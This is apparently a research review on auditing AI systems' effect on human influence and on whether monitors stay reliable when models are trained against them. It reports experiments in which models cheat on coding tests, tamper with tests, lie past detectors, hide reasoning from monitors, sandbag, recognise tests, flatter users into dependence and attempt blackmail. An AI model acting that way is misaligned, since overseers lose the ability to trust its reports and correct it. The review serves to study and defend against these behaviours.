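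The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. This is weak reassurance, since the objective might be measuring the wrong thing. If a false belief raises the score, an auditor can't use the score to detect harm from the deception and would need separate evidence, such as a check on whether people's beliefs about one another are true. The paper does suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others and how those others are likely to behave.

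They also take precautions against flaws in the measure, which they say will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. Their AI maximises it only softly, by choosing actions at random but favouring those that score higher. A setting controls how strongly it favours them. At a low setting, one extra bit on the measure makes an action twice as likely, and at a setting ten times higher, about 1,000 times as likely. Lower settings reduce the optimisation pressure, but they also make the AI more likely to choose actions that actually disempower people. Another option is to use the measure only as a limit, so that the AI pursues some other task but may not let people's long-term power decline.

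All of this is theory illustrated with very small models. The authors call for independent attempts to break the design and plan a separate paper on estimating the measure at scale. One concern is that the AI calculates its score from its own model of the world and human behaviour. If training makes that model too optimistic about what people can achieve, the score will rise while people's power stays the same.

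### Loss measured from a fixed starting point

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a measure of power to analyse an AI that optimises the user's approval instead. The AI can only give advice. The user follows the advice for a share ε of their behaviour and acts independently the rest of the time. Each message can increase this reliance, and the increase is larger when the user is more independent. A message that builds reliance, such as flattery, earns slightly less approval at first, but users who rely on the AI rate its later answers more highly. The AI therefore gains from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one numerical example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

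Oberman's disempowerment index compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can now expect to achieve:

Dis(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V(t)]

The first term is the value the person could have obtained from their initial situation, x₀, without the AI. The second is the average value they can expect from time t onwards, given how the AI behaves. Both terms use the goals the person had at the start. Oberman divides the loss into two parts. One comes from changes in the person's situation, such as money already spent on bad advice. The other is the value they can no longer guarantee if the advice becomes as harmful as possible. The index then gives credit for advice that is better than this worst case.

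Without the fixed starting point, an auditor could miss a gradual loss. Suppose that each month the AI takes over a tenth of the decisions a person still makes independently. In Oberman's simplest example, the share of value the person can guarantee equals their remaining independence, so it falls to 90% after one month and 81% after two. An auditor who compares each month with the one before and accepts drops of up to 10 percentage points would approve every month. After 20 months, the person could guarantee only about 12% of the original value.

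Oberman proves a similar result for safety checks on individual messages. One such check requires that no message shift a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every message passes, because reliance determines how far a message can shift behaviour, and the permitted shift grows with it. Testing reliance once at launch doesn't help either, since later conversations can raise it. A limit works only if the conversation can't change it. For example, a cap on reliance limits how much of their guarantee the person loses, though it doesn't reverse harm already done.

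A fixed starting point would also help with an assistant that persuades users to want whatever it can easily deliver, because the index would still measure the result against their original goals. However, someone who changes their mind for good reasons would also seem worse off. Oberman leaves changes in people's goals to future work and assumes that their unassisted ability stays the same, although skills fade when people stop using them. An auditor would have to record both goals and abilities before people start using the AI, which is no longer possible for many current users.

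Auditors would also need to report the parts of the index separately. If an AI always recommends what a person would have done anyway, the index is zero no matter how much the person relies on the AI. But the person would have little protection if the advice changed, and only the part of the index that measures guaranteed value shows this.

### Training on one measure and auditing with another

Oberman's model supports the case for training on human influence, because it shows that leaving influence out of the reward doesn't make an AI neutral. An AI trained on approval instead may earn more reward by making people dependent. Heitzig and Potham have also corrected several known faults of empowerment, including its failure to account for human error and for how power is shared. Training on their measure could well leave people better off than training on approval alone.

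But every fault described here was found by comparing a score with something outside it. Yang and colleagues found the harm to the bystander by measuring effects on that person, whom the assistant's score ignored. A better measure will probably have fewer faults, but finding the rest will still require evidence that didn't shape the AI. This seems to be the strongest reason to keep a separate indicator for audits, even if developers train on a good one.

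The two positions are compatible as long as the audit measure doesn't share its errors with the one used in training. Oberman notes that the measures proposed by Heitzig and Potham could also serve in the disempowerment index, but they would be a poor choice for auditing an AI already trained on them. The auditor would do better to use different assumptions about people's goals and behaviour, and to observe what people manage to do instead of relying on the AI's model of them.

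None of these studies directly tests whether withholding an indicator from training keeps it valid. Researchers would have to train some models on an influence indicator, withhold it from others, and check how well it tracks people's real influence in each group. Yang and colleagues came closest when they added the bystander's empowerment to the reward for one group of assistants but not the other. The bystander's own reward, which neither group trained on, was higher with the assistants trained on empowerment. This is evidence that training on an indicator can help the people it describes. But the researchers compared average outcomes, which don't show whether the bystander's empowerment became a better or worse guide to the bystander's reward. Their assistants also had few ways to raise the score dishonestly, since they could move boxes and freeze people but couldn't talk to anyone.

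## Experiments in which a monitor was part of the reward

Language models talk to people and write out their reasoning, so they have many more ways than a box-moving assistant to get a good score without deserving it. Researchers have studied this mostly with monitors that look for cheating or lying. They can put a monitor's verdict into the reward and compare it with what the model did, because they can often check independently whether a model cheated on, say, a programming test. A loss of human influence is much harder to check independently.

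### Cheating on coding tests

This line of work began with an experiment at OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how the company monitored one of its most advanced models while training it on coding tasks. The model had to add features to a piece of software until a set of automatic tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker language model, with written instructions to look for attempts to get round the tests.

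During training, the model found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or make the program skip them. The researchers could find both tricks afterwards with a simple text search, so they could count the cases the monitor missed. The monitor, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cases when it saw the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, but 60% when it saw only the actions and final outputs. False alarms were about equally common either way.

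The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks that made cheating easy to commit and measure. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. This time the monitor saw only the chain of thought. When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated more and more often, but by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case.

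In a second run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first model. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. Someone relying only on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped.

The researchers also used the monitor to filter finished work, giving each model up to 32 attempts to produce a solution the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model with the monitor in its reward produced more genuine solutions than the model without it, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly, while the other model's share stayed low. By the middle of training, the model without the monitor in its reward often failed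 all 32 attempts. This uses a lot of compute, but the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

A developer could in principle stop training before the turning point. Baker and colleagues could locate that point only because they had a separate measure of cheating, and they doubt that developers will have one for harder and more varied tasks. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning somewhat weaker or more expensive models, to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring.

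The experiment was narrow. The cheating was crude, and the researchers say it could succeed only because the monitor didn't look at the model's actions. They also acknowledge that the monitor had a milder influence on the company's own training, where they used its alarms to decide which faulty tasks to repair. This is the repeated adjustment described earlier. They found no evidence that it had weakened the monitor, but they wanted further research on how much of this adjustment a monitor can undergo before it becomes less reliable.

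### Rewards that conflict

In the second run, the two parts of the reward worked against each other, because cheating helped the model pass the tests but the model lost the reward if it wrote about cheating. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) builds a general classification on this idea. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the classification: a reward for the chain of thought can be aligned with the reward for the outcome, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it. When the two conflict, training can preserve the unwanted behaviour while the model stops mentioning it.

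A coding model could face all three. A reward for stating where each idea came from is aligned with the reward for passing the tests, since the model can earn both in full. A reward for writing in short sentences is orthogonal, since it has little to do with how the model solves the task. But if the easiest way to pass is to tamper with the tests, a penalty for mentioning the tampering conflicts with the reward for passing. A developer can look for such conflicts before training, although it may not know which shortcuts its tasks allow.

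In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the aligned case. They gave language models the same task with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to misstate a fact, then trained the models to describe that influence in their reasoning. They used three training methods, one of which was reinforcement learning with a reward based on a monitor's judgement. All three generally improved monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can tell what a model is doing from what the monitor sees. A monitor's judgement can therefore be part of the reward without making the monitor unreliable, at least when the model gets more reward for disclosing the influence than for concealing it.

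The paper also explains why such improvements are hard to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular answer 80% of the time when the prompt suggests it and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 100 responses to prompts with the suggestion, 80 give that answer, and at least 40 of those would not have done so without the suggestion. If the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 to the suggestion, those 48 might include all 40 or only 8 of them, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. In one of the paper's tests, a score based on the upper limit rose by about 12 points after training while a score based on the lower limit fell by about 6, so the test could not show whether the monitor had become better at detecting answers caused by the suggestion.

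Avoiding a conflict may not be enough either. Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning could be hard to monitor even when a faulty reward applied only to the output (*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

### Detectors that produced honest models

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) provide the most useful counter-evidence, because the same kind of training sometimes produced honest models and sometimes dishonest ones. They imagined a developer with two groups of reviewers. Careful reviewers recognise lies but are expensive, while cheap reviewers prefer a lie if they don't notice it. A lie detector reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious answers to the careful group. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point, and a detected lie −1, so a model could still score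 highest by lying without getting caught.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, and about 65,000 example conversations. Each conversation contained facts, a question about them, and both a truthful and a deceptive answer. Under a reinforcement learning method that let the model try out its own answers, training with a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers, while training with one that caught 57% produced a model that lied in 93%. Deception jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%.

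Some arithmetic makes this threshold look surprisingly high. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

On average, lying earns more than the 1 point for a truthful answer only if the detection rate t is below one third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie would earn about 0.3 points, so a model that lied indiscriminately would have done worse than an honest one. The trained models did better because their lies were harder to detect than average. Cundy and Gleave found that these models escaped the detector used in training with very high probability. A detection rate measured on ordinary lies before training can therefore be badly wrong afterwards.

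Two other training choices made honesty more likely. The first was stronger regularisation, here a larger penalty for moving away from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew, but the weakest penalties left around 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. The second was training the model on a fixed collection of answers instead of letting it try new ones, which kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. But the starting model had already learned to be honest, so regularisation could preserve that honesty, and the researchers aren't sure that developers of the largest models could use such strong penalties. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, strong regularisation, and additional monitoring that isn't used in training.

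Cundy and Gleave later studied these conditions more broadly with Taufeeque and Heimersheim in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). Obfuscation means that misbehaviour continues but the monitor no longer detects it. According to Zhou and Tao, the outcome depended jointly on the strength of the detector, the amount of regularisation and the optimisation pressure. Cheating and evasion were common when regularisation was weak, while training produced honest models when there was enough regularisation and a large enough penalty for setting off the detector. So a heavier penalty doesn't always make matters worse. In OpenAI's experiment, the problem came from longer training against the same monitor, but a penalty that is too small may leave a net reward for cheating from the start.

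A more encouraging result comes from the company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false factual claims by Gemma 3, an open language model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when the model had successfully retracted or corrected a false claim, and used the probes' scores as part of the reward.

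False claims fell by 58% when the trained model was combined with a system that detected and corrected errors as the model wrote. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model itself making fewer false claims. It still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it hadn't improved just by saying less. The reward probes also seemed to still work after training, selecting good corrections about as well from the trained model's internal activity as from the original model's, although this check used a single training run.

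It may have helped that the probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the model being trained could affect its score only through the text it wrote. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in their setting it was easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, but they warn that further optimisation might change this. Their evaluation wasn't fully independent, because the same language model labelled examples for the probes and graded the final results. The labels and grades could therefore share errors, although the researchers checked many of the model's judgements by hand.

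### The same reading from opposite behaviour

Zhou and Tao found that a monitor's score may not reveal which kind of model developers have produced. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, using short programming problems. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the reward, and two hidden tests, which were not used in training. A program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as cheating. In an earlier model, most such programs contained the answer that the visible test expected.

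Two of the monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because a model that copies an expected answer can settle on it at once. One checked at five points in the reasoning, and the other checked only a quarter of the way through. Before the experiment, each monitor scored a cheating output higher than an honest one about three times in four. The researchers then made each monitor part of the reward and trained three models with it, changing only the random seed.

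| Monitor in the reward | Median monitor score | Outputs that cheated | Outputs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five points, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| Quarter mark, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Quarter mark, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Quarter mark, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |
| None | 1 | 98.4% | 0% |

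All six models trained with these monitors had a median score of zero. Only the hidden tests showed that three of them cheated in 9 to 16% of their outputs and the other three in 88 to 94%. Average scores didn't separate the two groups either. With the five-point monitor, they were between 0.014 and 0.019 in every run, and with the quarter-mark monitor, the model that cheated most had the lowest average.

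Six runs are too few to estimate how often training ends well or badly, but they show that the same reading can accompany either outcome. The setting also made evasion easier. Regularisation was weak, and the penalty depended only on how an output compared with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which made a score of zero easy to reach. Even the three better models still cheated, and they might have become worse if training had continued.

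A third monitor, a probe, failed for a simpler reason. The researchers had checked it at one position in the model's output but read it at a different position during training. Its score stayed near zero from the first recorded step, while all three models trained with it ended up cheating in 95 to 97% of outputs. We can learn little from this about how models respond to working probes, but an auditor who saw only the score could not have told whether the probe was broken or the model was behaving well.

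### Reading a monitor after training against it

If false alarms are rare, the share of outputs that a monitor flags is roughly

flagged share = detection rate × cheating rate

Suppose an auditor knows from earlier tests that a monitor withheld from training catches 95% of cheating. If it flags 9.5% of outputs, about 10% of all outputs are probably cheats. A developer then trains against the monitor, and it flags only 0.5%. If the detection rate is still 95%, cheating has fallen to about 0.5%. If the detection rate has dropped to 1%, half of all outputs are cheats. The auditor can't tell these two cases apart without measuring cheating in another way.

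A small independent check may be enough to detect frequent cheating. If an auditor thoroughly examines 30 randomly chosen outputs and finds no cheating, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 10%. Such a check would easily have distinguished Zhou and Tao's worst models from an honest one. To detect rare misbehaviour, the auditor would need a much larger sample or a monitor that still works.

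The monitor's scores may also retain some information after its verdicts become useless. In one of Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models, most lies scored below the threshold for an alarm, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Auditors should therefore ask for the full scores, though Zhou and Tao's averages give them reason not to rely on those scores.

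### From monitors to human influence

None of these experiments measured human influence, so applying their results to an influence indicator requires inference. How well they apply probably depends on the indicator's input. Some indicators are very similar to a monitor. For example, a developer might use Sharma and colleagues' work to build a classifier that scores conversations for signs of disempowerment. The assistant writes part of each conversation, so if the score is part of the reward, the assistant could learn to avoid the wording that the classifier detects while still steering the user's decisions. OpenAI's result seems to apply here with little change.

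Other indicators record what people choose. An assistant can't edit those choices directly, so the score should be harder to raise dishonestly, but the assistant may still control the options. For example, a hiring assistant's score for human influence might be how often a manager rejects its first recommendation. The assistant could put a slightly weaker candidate first and a nearly identical but slightly stronger one second. The manager would often pick the second, which would produce a high score even though the assistant had already determined what sort of person would get the job.

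These experiments provide little evidence about whether indicators of social outcomes, such as AI's share of national income, would stay valid, because a single developer could hardly train against such indicators.

The classification by Kaufmann and colleagues suggests checking any indicator a developer could train on against the developer's other rewards. A reward for speed can conflict with one for consulting the user, because an assistant finishes sooner if it doesn't stop to ask. If the developer rewards both, the assistant may score highest by asking questions whose answers change nothing. Anthropic's findings and Oberman's model suggest that rewarding user approval can also conflict with human influence.

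Other rewards look harmless or helpful. A reward for correct grammar is probably orthogonal to human influence. A reward for doing what users ask should be aligned with the kind of audit suggested earlier, which varies what test users want and checks whether outcomes change to match. Suppose 80% of the test users who want a morning appointment get one, but so do 40% of those who want the afternoon. By Fu and colleagues' calculation, at least half of the first group's morning appointments depended on what the users wanted. To raise this figure, a booking assistant has to pay attention to the request, which may well be easier than faking attention.

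The conditions that favoured honesty are harder to reproduce for influence. Cundy and Gleave could measure their detector's sensitivity because they knew which answers were lies. To do the same for an influence indicator, a researcher could build assistants that secretly ignore users' wishes in a known share of cases and count how many of those cases the indicator catches. The researcher would have to repeat the measurement after training, because a detector that was accurate before training may not stay accurate. Nobody knows whether the sensitivity threshold for influence would be near 70%. Regularisation would help only if the starting model already left decisions to people, and a model trained on approval may not do so.

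## Experiments in which a withheld monitor still became less reliable

If a monitor stays out of the reward, a model can't learn to evade it by being rewarded for doing so. But the monitor still reads the model's text, and training the model on other things can change that text, or the behaviour behind it, enough to make the monitor less reliable.

### Penalties on the output that changed the reasoning

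One compromise is to penalise bad final outputs and leave the chain of thought (CoT) alone, so that a monitor can still read it. A 2025 research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, tests this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one puzzle, the model read which objects set off a detector and worked out whether a new object would do the same. It lost reward each time it used the word "detector" in its final explanation. There was no penalty for using the word in its reasoning, but in some runs the model stopped using it there too.

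In a second task, the model had to send the size of the largest island in a grid to a checking program, but the researchers had shifted the expected answer by a random amount. The model could succeed reliably only by cheating, either by reading the answer in the program's code or by altering the program. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's output, the phrase almost disappeared from its reasoning. The model still read the expected value from the code and succeeded as often as before, but it typically called that value the "answer" instead.

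A competent monitor would cope with one missing phrase, so the researchers replaced the word penalty with one based on a language model's judgment of whether the output mentioned reading the checking code. This judge wasn't given the reasoning or the commands, yet mentions of reading the code became rarer in the reasoning as well. In most attempts, the model being trained wrote that it couldn't see code it had just read. It succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without the penalty, and nearly all of those successes must have involved cheating.

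The researchers suggest two causes. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. Later text also depends on earlier text, so reasoning that avoids a subject makes it easier to write an output that avoids it. The reward then reinforces both the reasoning and the output.

Each cause suggests a remedy. One is to train two models, a "mind" that reasons and a "face" that writes the output. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs, and training took about 30% longer in the one setting where the researchers reported the time. The other is to apply the output penalty only to the output text, while rewarding the reasoning only for completing the task. The researchers proposed this in a discussion of the note but had not yet tested it.

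Cheating took little thought in these tasks, so the model lost nothing by leaving it out of its reasoning. Some readers of the note also expected less spillover in larger models, which may distinguish more clearly between reasoning and answers. In November 2025, the researchers followed the note with a paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a later finding by Hadida and colleagues that obfuscation learned from output training can carry over to tasks the model never trained on.

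### Control over the reasoning text

To evade a monitor, a model would also need to control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on over 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid a certain word or write only in lowercase. The current frontier models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. One model noticed that it had used a forbidden word and then used it four more times. The frontier models were much better at controlling their final outputs, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3% according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

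Larger open models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's score to less than a tenth of what it had been. OpenAI found the low scores reassuring but didn't know why they were low or whether they would last. It therefore began publishing the score for each new frontier model as an early warning.

The score rose sharply within six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Financial Express, citing the company's report on the model's safety tests, says Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. All three figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). An earlier score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking isn't directly comparable because it is for reasoning 10,000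 characters long, and models have less control over longer reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no percentages but confirms that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had seen no evidence that it hid reasoning in a code. Most of these results show what Astra can do when someone asks it to hide, and it also violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But an auditor who relies on the reasoning can no longer count on the model being mostly unable to hide things, and now has to assume that it won't try.

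The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the next version of Astra was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He adds that monitors could still catch particular sabotage attempts when they also saw the model's actions.

### Why newer models are harder to monitor

OpenAI said that it hadn't caused Astra's decline by training directly on the reasoning text. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. Outside researchers suspected the architecture because, according to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the model repeats some of its internal computation before it writes the next token, so it can do more work without writing anything down. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on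 LessWrong, raises another possibility that OpenAI's explanation left out, which is that training text may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study from November, examined several causes together. Its two proxies for monitorability were how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and the control score from the March study.

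The first proxy depends partly on pretraining, the initial fitting of a model to text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. The link is awkward because developers want pretraining to lower perplexity.

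Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written text. So architecture can matter, but this doesn't establish that recurrent depth caused Astra's decline. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the reasoning. But the March study found that reinforcement learning reduced control in one small model, so the effect probably depends on the tasks and the model.

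The researchers call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can follow instructions about its reasoning may not use that ability to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Even so, Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. If they are right, a monitor kept entirely out of training could still become much less useful when the developer builds a better model.

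### Recognising a test

Instead of reading the chain of thought, auditors can stage a situation and record what the model does. This fails if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour in response. A model can develop this recognition, called evaluation awareness, without training on that test.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes work from OpenAI's collaboration with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It examines o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't simply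 started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee a task, beyond what the task describes. For example, o3 considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for a requirement. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test, including some where the reasoning did not get longer. It makes sense as a general skill, because training tasks have graders and a model that thinks about what the grader checks will often earn more reward. The skill carries over to a withheld test because that test also has a grader.

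Later training didn't reliably remove metagaming. In a test that gave o3 an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of capability training and release. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest in that second test, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. The researchers were still working on a way to distinguish these explanations. They also found metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled from ordinary use, although this counts only what the model wrote down.

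Suppose an influence audit measures how often an assistant consults its user before important decisions. The assistant does so 60% of the time in ordinary use, but always when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the audit result is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. If it recognises nine tenths, the result is 96%. The second result is 28 points higher, although users have gained no influence and nobody has trained the assistant on the audit.

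### Training for informative reasoning without a monitor

Training can also make a withheld monitor more reliable. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about the output, using the same mutual information that appears in the definition of empowerment. For each prompt, the model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. An attempt earns more reward if its output is likelier after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in the average attempt:

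reward = log [ p(output | own reasoning) / average p(output | each attempt's reasoning) ]

Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning but 20% after each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward is log2(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. If the reasoning is so generic that the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The full method also divides by the length of the output and concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

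A model could earn this reward with a private code, for instance by mentioning the weather whenever it is about to cheat. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. They used neither a monitor nor labels for bad behaviour, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, and another had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. The third was trained on invented documents. These first taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that would have it shut down for reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, and nobody rewarded the model for hiding anything, but its reasoning still became harder to monitor.

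| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened reasoning | Completeness and clarity, out of 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Training against a monitor | Outputs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Training against a monitor | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about a monitor | Denials of a product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Documents about a monitor | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

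The first model had scored 3.79 before it learned to shorten its reasoning, so it recovered a little over half of a fairly small loss. It kept about 80% of the reduction in length. For the second model, cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all outputs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less and not because its reasoning became more candid. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining cheating (54.5%) but also flagged about a fifth of honest outputs.

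The method also helped with undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether a response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe responses equally, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points.

These results are encouraging because the monitors improved even though the retraining did not use them. Training on something correlated with a withheld measure can strengthen that measure as well as weaken it. But the researchers had damaged the three models on purpose, and they leave open whether the gains would appear in stronger models or survive later training and pressure to evade monitors. The mutual information score is also now a training target, so a developer would need other evidence to check that the reasoning had become more informative.

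### How far this applies to human influence

How much the problems described here would affect a human-influence indicator depends on what the indicator takes as input. All of them apply to a monitor that checks the chain of thought for signs that an assistant considered its user's wishes. The assistant may leave those signs out because of training on its outputs, or it may decide without writing anything down.

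A classifier that reads conversations with users doesn't depend on the chain of thought, but it reads final outputs, which models control much better than their chain of thought. Spillover is a risk here too. If a developer penalises pushy language in customer service, the assistant may drop it in every setting and still steer people by choosing which options to mention. Scores from a withheld classifier that had learned to detect pushy language would then improve.

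Staged tests avoid this if they record outcomes instead of wording. The audit suggested earlier, which varies what test users want, records outcomes. But evaluation awareness could inflate its scores, as in the example with 68% and 96%. The third model in Anwar and colleagues' experiment learned to hide from a monitor it had only read about. This is a concern for audits too, because a developer might keep an audit's scores out of training but still train on a published description of how the audit works. Auditors could keep the details secret, but then outsiders couldn't check the method. Auditors could instead compare real requests that happen to differ, so that the assistant sees only ordinary use.

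An indicator based on records of intermediate steps could also lose information as models improve. When an assistant drafts a plan, asks for approval and then makes a booking, an auditor can see where the user stepped in. A more capable assistant may do all of this in one step. The user may have as much influence as before, but the records would no longer show it.

Indicators based on people's later choices avoid most of these problems. An auditor might count how many people reverse an assistant's decision within six months, or stop using the assistant for that kind of decision. The assistant doesn't write this record, and controlling its own reasoning doesn't affect it. There is also no staged test for the assistant to recognise.

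The assistant's effect on users remains a problem. If it persuades them to want what they got, or makes a decision hard to undo, they will reverse few decisions and so appear satisfied. People also reverse decisions for reasons unrelated to AI, which an auditor could account for by comparing users with a randomly chosen group who decide without the assistant. This comparison wouldn't remove the effect of persuasion, so the auditor would again need a fixed starting point like the one in Oberman's index.

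## What developers' records show about withholding

In an experiment with one model and one reward, a researcher can keep a monitor out of training by leaving it out of a few lines of code. A company that builds a large model has many teams writing training tasks, several kinds of reward, and training data left over from earlier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how they try to keep some measurements out of training, and of times they failed. The companies wrote much of this evidence about themselves and left out some details for commercial reasons, but it is the most direct available on how withholding works in practice.

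### Anthropic's three-part split

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview, which the company uses heavily for its own work, might tamper with the company's systems or research. The assessment relies on alignment tests and monitors, so Anthropic had to consider whether training had taught the model to do well on them in a narrow way.

Anthropic's main safeguard copies the usual division of data in machine learning. Researchers fit a model to a training set, compare versions on a validation set, and save a test set for the final result. Anthropic treats its audits, its monitoring during training and its monitoring of deployed models as the test set. Staff don't train against these or use them to try out fixes. When they find a problem this way, they build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates it and try out fixes on that. The training data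 for the fix describe different situations from both the audit and the recreated problem.

Suppose an influence audit finds that a travel assistant often books a trip before the user has chosen between two options. Staff could write 50 booking scenarios that recreate the problem and use them to compare fixes. They would train the assistant on other tasks, such as editing documents or ordering supplies, and rerun the audit only when they had finished. If the audit result then improves, the assistant has probably learned something general about leaving choices to people, because the training included no bookings.

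Anthropic gives two examples. In the first, a model refused too many requests about AI safety research. Staff found that an imbalance between existing datasets had taught it to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features, and they corrected this without training on any safety research requests. In the second, some Claude models had attempted blackmail in tests. Fixing this took several months and used training data very unlike the test. The company has deliberately chosen not to address some other behaviours, such as whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied their causes closely enough. But for simple faults, such as refusing harmless requests, Anthropic considers it reasonable to train on the situations where the fault occurs.

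Anthropic also uses canary strings to keep public tests out of its training data. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a test's publisher includes in its files so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. This method misses copies of the test with the string removed and articles that describe the test in other words. Anthropic also says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training.

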